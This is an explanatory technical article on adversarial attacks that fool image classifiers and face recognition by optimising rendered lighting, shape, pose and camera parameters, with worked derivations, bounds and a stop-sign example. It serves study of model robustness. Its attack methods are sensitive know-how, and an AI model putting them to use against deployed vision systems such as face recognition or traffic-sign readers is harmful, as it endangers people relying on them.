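# Gradient-based adversarial optimisation of lighting and other physical scene parameters

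## Attacking a vision model through the scene instead of the pixels

Adversarial optimisation of scene parameters finds scenes that a computer-vision model gets wrong. The attacker describes a scene with numbers, such as the direction and brightness of a lamp, and a program draws a picture from them. The attacker then uses calculus to work out how to change the numbers so that the model does worse on the next picture. Researchers have used the method to probe face recognition and traffic-sign classifiers, and to make harder training images. It grew out of an older attack that changes the picture's pixels directly, and it uses nearly all of the same vocabulary and mathematics, so the pixel attack is the easiest place to start.

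### Adversarial examples in pixels

An image classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each class of object. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the paper's best-known demonstration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no viewer would notice.

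Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average size m. If every pixel value shifts by ε in whichever direction pushes the sum towards the wrong answer, the sum moves by εmn. This total grows with n even when ε stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values.

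To search for such an input, the attacker tries to increase a loss, usually the cross-entropy L(f(x), y) = −ln p, where y is the correct label and p is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is 0.15 at p = 86% and 1.56 at p = 21%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower L, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise L.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label y* in advance and raises −L(f(x), y*) instead, which makes y* more probable.

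Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute derivatives through it. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box case for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. An attacker who can't compute derivatives can estimate them from the model's outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

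The pixel attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here δ is the change to the image, with one entry δᵢ per pixel value, and ε is the largest absolute value any entry may have. The permitted images fill a box around x, known as an ℓ∞ ball in mathematics and a pixel norm ball in the attack literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step to the edge of the box:

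x′ = x + ε · sign(g), where g = ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

- x is the original image and x′ the altered one.
- g is the pixel gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
- sign replaces each derivative by +1 or −1 (or 0 where it vanishes), so that every pixel value moves by the same amount.
- ε is the limit from the problem above; in the panda picture it was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

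Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's robustness:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

- k counts the steps, and xₖ is the image after k of them.
- α is the length of a single step in each pixel value.
- gₖ is the pixel gradient at the current image xₖ.
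- Π is the projection, which for a box just means resetting any pixel value that has strayed beyond ε to the nearest permitted value.

The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss. For the attacker it is ascent.

### Why researchers left the pixel ball

Mądry and colleagues explain that if a network's loss stays low for every change in a permitted set, no attack within that set can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set, so the choice of set matters a great deal. They used the pixel box, which was already a common choice, and left richer notions of image similarity to future research. The box is convenient because it requires no knowledge of how an image is formed.

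Two founding papers argued that independent pixel changes are the wrong set of perturbations to consider for a camera in the physical world. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, November 2017) first made the case, and *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, August 2018) took it further. A pixel in a photograph records light reflected from the scene, so moving a lamp changes thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that depends on the scene's shapes and surfaces. A pixel attack can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour without following any such pattern. Physically, that amounts to changing the albedo (the share of light that a surface reflects) separately at every point, as if someone had repainted the object dot by dot.

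Zeng and colleagues tested whether pixel attacks correspond to physical changes in a scene. They attacked the pixels of 233 rendered images, then searched for surface directions, lighting and materials that would reproduce the altered images when rendered. They tried six combinations of optimiser and step size, but the mismatch between the rendering and its target hardly fell. On the network AlexNet, the wrong label survived re-rendering in only 8 cases, and the correct label returned in most of the others. This suggests that pixel attacks do not commonly match a change in lighting or shape. However, a failed search does not prove that no such scene exists, and the researchers acknowledge that their rendering model is imperfect.

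The objection is also practical, because someone who can rewrite every pixel already controls the link between the camera and the model, whereas moving a lamp requires no access to the system. *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, 2023) calls pixel-bounded attacks less important in practice for a related reason, which is that nobody would expect to encounter such changes.

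### Putting a renderer in front of the network

The alternative is to let the attacker change only the scene. A renderer r turns a list of scene parameters θ into an image x = r(θ), and the image goes to the network as before. The problem becomes:

maximise L(f(r(θ)), y) over θ, with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε

θ₀ is the starting scene, and ε now limits the change in the parameters. With the ℓ∞ norm, the condition says that no single parameter may move by more than ε. (Papers on pixel attacks often write θ for the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and θ always means the scene.)

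Liu and colleagues called the set of permitted changes a parametric norm ball. It limits changes to the scene parameters instead of the pixels, but the problem is otherwise the same. In one of their experiments, each lighting coefficient could move by at most 0.1, and each point on an object's surface by at most 0.002 along each axis. The ball has far fewer dimensions than its pixel counterpart, since they described the lighting with 147 numbers, whereas a modest-sized image has 150,528 pixel values. Yet a permitted change of light can alter some pixels by amounts that would look like obvious noise in a pixel attack, and the result can still look like an ordinary picture of the same object under different lighting.

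Limiting θ does not guarantee that the original label still applies. If the limit is loose enough to let the attack switch the lamp off, the image goes black and the model's mistake is not evidence of a weakness. To guard against this, Zeng and colleagues also clipped changes in pixel intensity at a fixed threshold when they had derivatives, though the clipped image no longer quite matched the scene.

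The attack itself is a loop of five lines:

1. Render: compute the image x = r(θ).
2. Classify: compute f(x) and the loss L.
3. Differentiate: compute the pixel gradient g, then the scene gradient Jᵀg.
4. Step: move θ in a direction that the scene gradient supplies.
5. Project: bring θ back to the nearest permitted scene if it has left the ball.

The attacker repeats these lines until the model gives a wrong label or the attack reaches its step limit. The new term is J, the Jacobian of the renderer, which contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every scene parameter. The product Jᵀg applies the chain rule. For each parameter, it multiplies each pixel's derivative with respect to that parameter by the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel, then sums over all pixels.

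Suppose a lamp lights a stop sign from a compass direction of 40° and a height of 60° above the horizon, and the attacker may change each angle by up to 20°. The model gives "stop sign" a probability of 90%, so the loss is 0.105. The scene gradient is +0.02 per degree of direction and −0.01 per degree of height. To raise the loss, the attacker increases the direction by 5° and reduces the height by 5°, which moves the lamp to 45° and 55°. If the loss were linear, it would rise by 0.15, and the probability of "stop sign" would fall to about 77%. The loss is not exactly linear, so the attacker renders the scene again and computes new derivatives before the next step. If the signs of the derivatives stay the same, four steps bring the lamp to 60° and 40°, the limits of the allowed range. A fifth step would take it to 65° and 35°, so projection returns it to 60° and 40°. The attack succeeds if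 "speed limit" becomes more probable than "stop sign" at any step.

Real runs look much the same but involve more numbers. Liu and colleagues rendered a T-shirt that a standard network labelled correctly with 86% confidence. After they optimised the lighting, the network's top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, and "t-shirt" had dropped to 21%. The loss defined above rose from 0.15 to 1.56. Their formulas minimise an objective, while the ones here maximise a loss, so the signs are reversed. They also use a single expression for both untargeted and targeted attacks. It is the cross-entropy of the label to suppress, minus the cross-entropy of the label to promote if the attack is targeted.

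This loop needs derivatives through the renderer as well as the network, so white-box access to the network is not enough. Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program that produces realistic pictures but no derivatives. Their Blender scenes had a movable lamp, with three numbers for its position and one for its brightness, plus another number for the general light. To estimate the derivative for one parameter, they nudged it up by a small amount h, then down by h, and divided the difference between the two losses by 2h. This zeroth-order method treats the network and the renderer together as a black box and requires two renderings for every parameter.

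### How rarely anyone has optimised light this way

Lighting was among the variables in both founding papers, but few researchers followed them. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering, 24 of which present attacks. It counts 15 works for texture, 7 for geometry, 5 for pose, 2 for illumination and 1 for sensors, with some works manipulating more than one of these. The two illumination works are the founding papers.

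The survey describes Zeng and colleagues as manipulating point lights. This fits the paper's Blender experiments, where no gradient passed through the renderer. The paper still belongs in the count because, in its other half, gradients passed through a differentiable renderer to an environment map, an image of the light arriving from each direction.

The figure of two should be at least four, though, because the survey's reference list omits work by two groups. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) adjusted nine lighting coefficients by sign-gradient steps inside an ℓ∞ ball. Their renderer is a short formula that multiplies a photograph of a face by the ratio of new shading to old, but it meets the definition, which requires only that a renderer map lighting to pixels and have derivatives. Venkatesh and colleagues used gradients from the rendering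 library PyTorch3D to optimise the position of a light together with the camera's pose and, in a larger version, the light's colour and the sign's shininess.

Other candidates are less clear. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) presents a method for any scene features that a differentiable renderer accepts, which in principle includes lighting. *Light as Deception* (2025) optimises the colour and direction of light against vision-language models, but it applies the light with IC-Light, a pretrained network for relighting photographs, rather than by simulating light in a scene. In *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues also used IC-Light, but they treated it as non-differentiable and used an evolutionary search instead, so their attack does not count as gradient-based.

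The counts of four and 15 are not directly comparable, since an equally close search would probably find more work on texture too. But lighting is still clearly a small part of the field. Hull and colleagues blame a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene, and they attribute the greater attention to texture to the field having started with flat images. *UNDREAM* (2025), which presents a framework meant to close the gap, describes how researchers have long had to choose between two kinds of software. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D provide gradients, but they lack complex weather and other simulation features and take specialist knowledge to set up. Platforms such as Unreal Engine and the driving simulator CARLA are more realistic but do not provide gradients, and attack researchers have mostly preferred them.

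## Describing lighting, shape and camera as bounded variables

An attack can only find scenes that its variables can describe. If the only lighting variable is the position of one lamp, the attack can never produce a scene with two lamps. If every direction in the sky has its own brightness variable, the attack may produce lighting that nobody could set up. Researchers have described light with as few as three numbers and shape with more than 30,000, and their limits on these numbers don't always keep the scene physically possible.

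### Light

The most direct description of lighting is an environment map, which stores one brightness for each direction. Zeng and colleagues attacked a map of this kind. A map of 64 by 32 directions would have 2,048 variables, or three times as many in colour. Using an environment map assumes that all light comes from far away, so every point on the object receives the same light from a given direction.

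Much of this detail doesn't show up in the picture if the surfaces are matt. A matt surface scatters light equally in all directions, so its brightness at any point depends on the total light arriving from the hemisphere it faces, weighted by the cosine of the light's angle from the surface normal. Adding up the light in this way blurs the map, so shifting a small bright patch by a few degrees barely changes the total.

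*Dressi* (2022), which presents a differentiable renderer, shows the same loss of detail when lighting is recovered from images. It describes an attempt to recover an unknown environment map from 20 views of an object in 1,000 optimisation steps. It reports that correct recovery was impossible with matt materials because the images held too few visual cues. For an attacker, this means most of the variables in a detailed map have almost no effect on how a matt object looks.

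Spherical harmonics keep the part of the light that does matter. They are smooth patterns on the sphere that play the role sine waves play for sound, and a weighted sum of them approximates the light:

u(ω) ≈ Σ Uₗₘ Yₗₘ(ω)

- u(ω) is the brightness of the light from direction ω.
- Yₗₘ is pattern m in band l. Band 0 is constant, band 1 varies from one side of the sphere to the other, and higher bands vary more finely.
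- Uₗₘ is the coefficient of that pattern, which the attacker changes.

Band l contains 2l + 1 patterns, so bands 0 to n together contain (n + 1)². Liu and colleagues used bands 0 to 6, which gives 49 coefficients for each of the three colour channels, or 147 lighting numbers in total.

Matt surfaces need far fewer. In 2001, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, showed that the nine coefficients of bands 0 to 2 give the light falling on a matt surface with an average error of only 1%. The shading formula in the appendix of Liu and colleagues makes the reason visible. To find how much one coefficient adds to a point's brightness, the formula multiplies the coefficient by the surface's albedo, by the pattern's value in the direction the surface faces, and by a weight that depends only on the band. Relative to band 0, the weights are:

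| Band | Coefficients per colour channel | Weight on a matt surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.02 |

Of the 49 coefficients per channel, the 18 in bands 3 and 5 have no effect in this renderer, so the attack has 31 variables per channel, or 93 in all. Averaged over all surface directions, changing a coefficient in band 4 has one sixth of the effect of the same change in band 2, and changing one in band 6 has one sixteenth.

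Zhang and colleagues kept only the first nine coefficients for their attack on face recognition. They estimated the surface directions and the original light from the photograph, then optimised these coefficients. For comparison, they relit faces with coefficients drawn at random between −ε and ε. The optimised light lowered the face's similarity to its reference image significantly more than the random light did.

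Cutting off the higher bands also constrains the lighting. Light built from bands 0 to 6 cannot contain a thin stripe or a sharp-edged spot, whatever the coefficients are. Liu and colleagues say this implicitly guards against unrealistic lighting, since smooth variation dominates everyday light. The constraint barely limits the attacker when the object is matt, because the missing detail would hardly have shown. On a shiny object, the cut-off would remove sharp reflections that an attacker might want to use. It also doesn't limit overall brightness or colour, so it can't replace a norm ball.

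Lamps close to the object need a different description, because their light reaches different points from different directions. Zeng and colleagues used five numbers to describe the single lamp and general light in their Blender classification scenes. They also attacked a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Those scenes had three lamps, each with a position and an energy, making 12 numbers in total.

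In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues also used four numbers per lamp, but placed the lamps in the plane of the picture. Each lamp has a horizontal and a vertical position, an intensity I and a radius r. At a distance d from its centre, it adds a brightness of I · exp(−d²/2r²), and the relighting network turns the sum over all lamps into a new photograph. The search could pile all the lamps onto one spot, so a penalty applies to any pair closer than a set distance. As written, the formula measures this distance over all four numbers, so two lamps in the same place can escape the penalty if their intensities or radii differ enough.

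The smallest set of lighting variables comes from the Preetham skylight, a model of daylight that Liu and colleagues used to restrict their attack to outdoor conditions. It has three parameters:

- the sun's angle from the point directly overhead, from 0° to 90°
- the sun's compass direction, from 0° to 360°
- turbidity, which describes how hazy the air is

A polynomial maps the sun's angle and the turbidity to harmonic coefficients up to band 6, and a rotation then accounts for the sun's compass direction. The renderer is unchanged, and one more application of the chain rule gives the gradients with respect to these three parameters.

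Liu and colleagues still found skylights that fooled the classifier, but these were harder to find than adversarial light with free coefficients. They attribute the difficulty to the small number of variables, which is plausible, but they give example images and no success rate. The skylight also restricts the kind of light, since every setting looks like some kind of daylight, whereas free coefficients also allow green light from below. A network trained on ordinary photographs has seen a lot of daylight, which may be part of why skylights fool it less easily.

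### Shape, pose, camera and material

Graphics programs usually store a shape as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Each corner, or vertex, has three coordinates. Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes until they had more than 10,000 vertices, and therefore more than 30,000 variables, to give the attack more freedom. Moving one vertex tilts only the triangles that meet there, so the change in the image is local.

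Zeng and colleagues instead attacked surface normals, the directions a surface faces, which they stored as two angles per pixel. This gives the attack nearly as much freedom as a pixel attack, and normals were the easiest of their three physical variables to attack, ahead of lighting and material. But neighbouring normals on a real object have to fit together into one surface, and independently chosen angles may not. Xiao, Yang and colleagues object in *MeshAdv* that the method may produce implausible shapes. They move mesh vertices, which always produces a surface, though it may be crumpled.

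Each object's pose takes up to six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. In the question-answering scenes, where objects stand on a flat floor, Zeng and colleagues needed only two for position and one for rotation.

A short list of meaningful variables also lets researchers test which of them made an attack effective. The classification scenes in Blender had 14 parameters in four groups: five for lighting, and three each for rotation, position and colour. Zeng and colleagues applied all 16 combinations of these groups to individual objects. For one object, the effects were roughly additive. For another, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the colour change caused a further drop of 26%.

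Camera variables are just as few. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a view of a car by the camera's pitch, compass direction around the car and distance from it, and describes the light with an environment map. The attack designs a paint pattern that hides the car from an object detector, so the paint has to work across different views and lighting. It searches for the views and lighting where the paint works worst and improves the pattern there. The one sensor attack in the *RenderBender* survey optimises the camera directly, rotating it around a reconstructed face until a recognition system accepts the face as a chosen person.

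Material parameters describe how a surface reflects light. Zeng and colleagues used one set for the whole object. Lou and colleagues stored four properties at each point: albedo, roughness, how metallic the surface is, and its normal. They built the car by Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. Ordinary splatting uses spherical harmonics to give each blob a colour that varies with the viewing angle. An attack on the harmonic coefficients can give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no single coat of paint can reproduce. Lou and colleagues removed this problem by storing the paint and the light separately.

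| Variable | How many numbers | Effect of changing one number |
|---|---|---|
| Environment map | One per direction, or three in colour | Global on matt surfaces, local in a mirror |
| Spherical harmonics, Liu and colleagues | 49 per colour channel | Global |
| Spherical harmonics, Zhang and colleagues | 9 | Global |
| One lamp and general light, Zeng and colleagues | 5 | Global |
| Three lamps, Zeng and colleagues | 12 | Global |
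| Preetham skylight | 3 | Global |
| Vertex positions | 3 per vertex, over 30,000 in all | Local |
| Surface normals | 2 per pixel | Local |
| Object pose | 3 to 6 per object | Whole object |
| Camera, Lou and colleagues | 3 | Whole image |
| Material, Zeng and colleagues | One set per object | Whole object |

### Limits on each number

The simplest limit gives every parameter its own permitted range. Projection then clips each parameter to its range, as it does for the pixel box, and this gives the nearest permitted scene because the ranges don't depend on each other. The widths have to differ between kinds of variable, which is why Liu and colleagues allowed 0.1 for a lighting coefficient and only 0.002 for a vertex coordinate. Differences in units also affect the direction of a step. The ranges can easily include physical limits. If the sun starts 80° from overhead and may move by 20°,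 the range runs from 60° to 90° rather than 100°, because the skylight model stops at the horizon.

An alternative to clipping is to rewrite the parameter so that it can't leave its range. Liu, Ruan and colleagues set each lighting parameter to A · tanh(q) + B and search over q, which can take any real value. B is the middle of the range, A is half its width, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. For a brightness between 0 and 2, A and B are both 1, so q = 0 gives a brightness of 1 and q = 2 gives 1.96.

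Bounding a variable with tanh suits the evolutionary search, which uses no derivatives, but is less convenient for a gradient attack because tanh flattens towards its ends. At q = 2 its slope is 0.07, compared with 1 at q = 0. This scales down the derivative with respect to q by the same factor, so raw-gradient steps become very small near the limit.

Angles need more care because 0° and 360° are the same direction. Suppose a lamp starts at a compass direction of 350° and may move up to 20° either way, so the permitted arc runs from 330° through north to 10°. If a step takes the lamp to 15°, subtracting 350° from 15° gives −335°. A program that clips this to −20° sends the lamp to 330°, the wrong end of the arc. The program should first add or subtract full turns until the difference lies between −180° and 180°. The difference is then +25°, which the program clips to +20°, sending the lamp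 to 10°.

Equal changes in angle don't always move the lamp by equal amounts, either. In the stop-sign example, the lamp stood 60° above the horizon, where a 20° change of compass direction moves it only about 10° across the sky. Directly overhead, the compass direction makes no difference. A box of a given size in these two angles therefore lets a lamp near the horizon move much farther than a high one. The two angles that Zeng and colleagues used for surface normals have the same defect.

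### Light that cannot be negative

Light intensity cannot be negative, so for lamps and environment maps the attacker sets the lower bound of each intensity to zero. Harmonic coefficients are harder to bound because a negative coefficient is valid and only reverses the sign of its pattern. The total light from each direction must still be non-negative, and that depends on all the coefficients together.

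Let a be the coefficient of the constant pattern, and b the coefficient of the band 1 pattern that is brightest overhead and darkest below. In real light, b is never larger than 1.73a, a limit reached when all the light comes from directly overhead. Suppose a = 0.20 and b = 0.15, and each may change by up to 0.1. Lowering a to 0.10 gives a ratio b/a of 1.5, and raising b to 0.25 gives 1.25, so either change alone is possible. Making both changes gives 2.5, which no real light can have, but clipping doesn't correct this because the point is still inside the box.

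When the higher bands are removed, the remaining patterns of a real lamp can add up to a negative value somewhere, because those bands would have cancelled the negative part. Rejecting every light with a negative sum is therefore too strict. Shirdhonkar (2005), in *Non-negative lighting and Specular Object Recognition*, found a more suitable condition. Shirdhonkar arranged the coefficients in a matrix whose eigenvalues always lie between the lowest and highest brightness of the light. If an eigenvalue is negative, no choice of higher bands can make the light physically possible. The condition can be enforced with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that can require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, as Shirdhonkar did, but this is much more work than clipping.

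Shirdhonkar also describes an older, simpler approach, which builds the light from many distant lamps in fixed directions, each with a brightness of zero or more, and converts the total to harmonics. The attacker's variables are then the lamps' brightnesses, so clipping works again. The result is only approximate, and shiny objects need a very large number of lamps.

Shirdhonkar considers it not too serious to ignore the condition that light cannot be negative when objects are matt and the harmonics are few, but the error grows exponentially with the number of harmonics. On a shiny sphere, negative light can produce a dark highlight that looks like a painted black dot. The update rule in Liu and colleagues does not enforce this condition, so some of their adversarial lights may be impossible to build. Their surfaces are all matt, which helps, but they use 49 coefficients per channel, well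 beyond the nine for which the problem is mild.

### Keeping a mesh smooth

A box around each vertex limits how far it moves, but neighbouring vertices can still move in opposite directions and cover the surface in tiny spikes. Xiao and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on differences between neighbours:

maximise L − λ Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖², summed over all pairs of connected vertices

- Δvᵢ and Δv_q are the displacements of two connected vertices from their original positions.
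- λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the loss L.

If two neighbouring points both move up by 0.002, the penalty for the pair is zero. If one moves up and the other down by the same amount, their movements differ by 0.004 and the penalty is 0.004² = 0.000016 before multiplying by λ. A box bound of 0.002 allows both cases equally. The penalty limits roughness but not the size of the movement, so on its own it would let the whole object shift any distance.

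The weight λ has no natural value, so Xiao and colleagues chose it by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 steps each. Even with the penalty, at least 98.6% of their targeted attacks succeeded against each of two classifiers when they changed only the shape. *RenderBender* lists other safeguards, including the Chamfer distance, which penalises points that end up far from any point of the original shape. Such terms help prevent a surface from passing through itself, which smoothness alone does not rule out.

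### Limits on the picture

Zeng and colleagues wanted changes that a viewer wouldn't notice, so with the differentiable renderer they clipped changes in pixel intensity at 18, which is 7% of the range if intensities run from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues set no such limit, and the largest change they illustrate alters some pixel by about 82% of the range.

A limit on pixel changes causes trouble because the attacker's variables are not pixels. For example, one lamp with brightness s might light two surfaces. The pixel showing the surface that faces the lamp has the value 100 × s, and the pixel showing the surface turned partly away has the value 40 × s. When the attack raises s from 1 to 1.3, the first pixel goes from 100 to 130 and the second from 40 to 52. The first change exceeds the limit of 18, so the program cuts that pixel back to 118. The second pixel has changed by only 12, so it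 stays at 52.

The network now receives the pair (118, 52), but no lamp can produce it, because the first pixel requires s = 1.18 and the second requires s = 1.3. Even if the network gets this image wrong, the attacker has not found an adversarial scene. Rendering with s = 1.3 gives (130, 52), which breaks the limit, and rendering with s = 1.18 gives (118, 47.2), which the network may well get right.

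A proper projection would move s to 1.18, the nearest brightness at which both pixels obey the limit. That value was easy to find with one lamp and two pixels, but a full image has many more constraints. When harmonic light falls on a fixed matt object, each pixel value is a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients, and the limit sets an upper and a lower bound on each sum. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 301,056 of these bounds, and finding the nearest scene that satisfies them all is a large optimisation problem. For shape and pose, the pixel values depend on the variables in a more complicated way, and the permitted scenes may not even form a single connected region. Shortening the whole move from the starting scene until the rendered image obeys the limit takes less computation. This always gives a real scene, though not necessarily the nearest one.

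Zeng and colleagues kept the cut-off and acknowledged that the mismatch could make attacks fail. They used small steps so that fewer pixels would cross the threshold, which required more iterations.

With Blender they instead subtracted a penalty, λ‖r(θ) − x₀‖², from the loss, where x₀ is the original image. Every image is then a direct render of a scene, because the program never edits pixels after rendering. However, the penalty sets no firm limit on how much the image can change. In the lamp example, the squared change is 376 at s = 1.18 and 1,044 at s = 1.3, and the attack will accept the larger change if it raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also used a penalty, mainly to avoid over- and underexposed pictures. They measured the change with LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's responses to the two images and matches human judgements of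 similarity better than pixel differences do.

A small change in the picture can still change the correct answer. In the question-answering scenes, Zeng and colleagues found that many attacks succeeded mainly by altering the colour of the object in the question. If a red cube turns purple, a network that stops answering "red" has made no mistake. They used a stronger penalty for these scenes (λ = 0.5, against 0.1 for classification) and, after inspecting the images, concluded that it had kept the original answers correct.

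## How the renderer supplies the gradient

The attack loop steps along the scene gradient Jᵀg, which combines the network's pixel gradient g with the renderer's Jacobian J. Its entry for a parameter θₖ is:

∂L/∂θₖ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂θₖ), summed over all pixel values i

- ∂L/∂xᵢ is entry i of g. It is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss.
- ∂xᵢ/∂θₖ is the entry of J in row i and column k. It is positive if increasing the parameter would brighten that pixel.

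J is usually too big to store. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 22 million entries with 147 lighting coefficients and about 4.5 billion with 30,000 vertex coordinates. Most programs therefore use reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks. They record the operations that produced the image, then work backwards through them from the loss. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all parameters, however many there are, but the program has to keep the intermediate results of the whole rendering in memory.

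### One patch under one lamp

A single matt patch is enough to work the chain rule by hand. Its brightness is

x = ρ · s · cos φ

where ρ is the albedo, s is the lamp's intensity and φ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and the surface normal. Take ρ = 0.5, s = 1.6 and φ = 60°, so that x = 0.4. The two derivatives are

- ∂x/∂s = ρ cos φ = 0.25
- ∂x/∂φ = −ρ s sin φ = −0.69 per radian, or −0.012 per degree

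Suppose the pixel gradient at this patch is −3, so darkening the patch raises the loss. Multiplying this gradient by the renderer's derivatives gives a scene gradient of −0.75 for intensity and +0.036 per degree for the angle. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by dimming the lamp or swinging it further to the side.

If a second patch is added with the same albedo, facing the lamp squarely and with a pixel gradient of +2, its derivative with respect to intensity is 0.5. It therefore adds 2 × 0.5 = +1 to the intensity gradient, which becomes −0.75 + 1 = +0.25. The attacker should now brighten the lamp, even though this makes the first patch worse for the attack. A pixel attack would darken the first patch and brighten the second. The gradient for the angle doesn't change, because the second patch's cosine is flat at 0°, so swinging the lamp by 5° still raises the loss by about 0.18.

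Some pixels contribute nothing to the gradient. A patch that faces away from the lamp stays black when the lamp moves slightly, and a pixel that is already pure white stays white when the lamp gets brighter. An attack that overexposes most of the picture therefore loses most of its gradient.

### Light adds up, but positions do not

If the objects, materials and camera stay fixed, light from different sources simply adds. With lamps of intensity s₁, s₂ and so on, the image is

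x = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …

where bₖ is the picture with only lamp k switched on, at an intensity of 1. The columns of J are these pictures. They don't depend on the intensities, so the attacker can compute J once and reuse it at every step. This remains true with shadows, mirrors and light that bounces between objects.

Harmonic coefficients work the same way. In the shading formula of Liu and colleagues, the derivative with respect to a coefficient is the product of the factors that multiply it, none of which depends on the light. The picture for a single harmonic pattern can contain negative values, so nobody could photograph it, but the sum still holds.

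The rule applies to the linear image, before the program clips bright pixels or applies the brightness curve used in ordinary image files. Each of those operations adds a factor to the chain rule. The network is nonlinear, so the loss is not linear in the light, and the attacker has to recompute g at every step.

Moving a lamp, by contrast, has a nonlinear effect. Swinging it from 60° to 30° off the normal raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.87, but another 30° raises it only to 1. The derivative with respect to angle therefore changes as the lamp moves, and J has to be recomputed. The skylight model is more strongly nonlinear because its polynomial contains powers of the sun's angle up to 13 and powers of turbidity up to 7. The dependence on shape is also nonlinear, because the surface normal enters the formula through the harmonic patterns.

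### Derivatives worked out by hand

Liu and colleagues worked out all their derivatives by hand and coded them, instead of using automatic differentiation. They could do this because they simplified the physics by assuming that surfaces are matt, each triangle has a single albedo, and all light comes from far away. Light also travels straight from the source to the surface and then to the camera, so there are no reflections between objects and no cast shadows.

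The lighting derivative is the one above. For shape, the chain has an extra link, since moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, and the tilt changes their shading:

∂x/∂v = (∂x/∂n) · (∂n/∂v)

Here v is a vertex position and n is the normal of a triangle with a corner at v. A triangle lying flat on the floor illustrates the last factor. One edge is on the y-axis, and the opposite corner is 2 units away along the x-axis. Raising that corner by 0.02 tilts the triangle by 0.02/2 = 0.01 radians, and the normal tilts towards the edge by the same angle. Sliding the corner along the floor leaves the normal unchanged. In general, the tilt is the corner's movement along the normal divided by the corner's distance from the opposite edge.

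Moving a vertex slightly can tilt a small triangle a lot. If a sphere of radius 1 has 10,000 vertices, its triangles are about 0.03 high, and moving one vertex by 0.002 can tilt the triangles around it by about 3.5°. This helps explain how an attack can change the shading enough to fool a classifier even when vertex movement is tightly limited.

Two of the paper's formulas contain slips that need correcting before they are implemented. The general chain rule for shape has ∂U/∂V, the derivative of the lighting with respect to the vertices, where it should have ∂I/∂V, the derivative of the image. The formula for the normal has the wrong sign, because the text defines the height vector as running from the edge to the corner and the formula is correct only for the opposite direction.

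The simplifications made the renderer fast. It handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, whereas OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500. Most attacks needed fewer than 10 iterations and took a few seconds. To fool the classifier from several cameras at once, Liu and colleagues summed the gradients from all the views.

They also left out changes in visibility (which surface a pixel shows), reasoning that these can be ignored when a movement is infinitely small. This discards part of the gradient for shape but is harmless for lighting, since changing the light doesn't move any outlines and their renderer casts no shadows.

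### Why edges break the derivative

Suppose the outline of an object crosses a pixel. The object has brightness 0.9 and covers the left 40% of the pixel, and the background has brightness 0.1. The pixel's value is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If the object moves right by 1% of the pixel's width, the value rises to 0.428, so the true derivative is 0.8 per pixel width.

Renderers usually shoot rays through a few points in the pixel and average the colours instead of calculating the covered area exactly. With points at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of the way across, two rays hit the object and two hit the background, and the average is 0.5. If the object moves by a tiny amount, each ray still hits the same thing and returns the same colour. Automatic differentiation therefore gives a derivative of 0 instead of 0.8. Using more rays brings the average closer to 0.42, but the derivative stays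 at 0.

So the argument for ignoring visibility holds for each ray, but not for the pixel. In the shape attacks of Liu and colleagues, the gradient covers the surface's shading but not the movement of its outline. The outline still moves in the next render, which changes the loss in a way the gradient did not account for.

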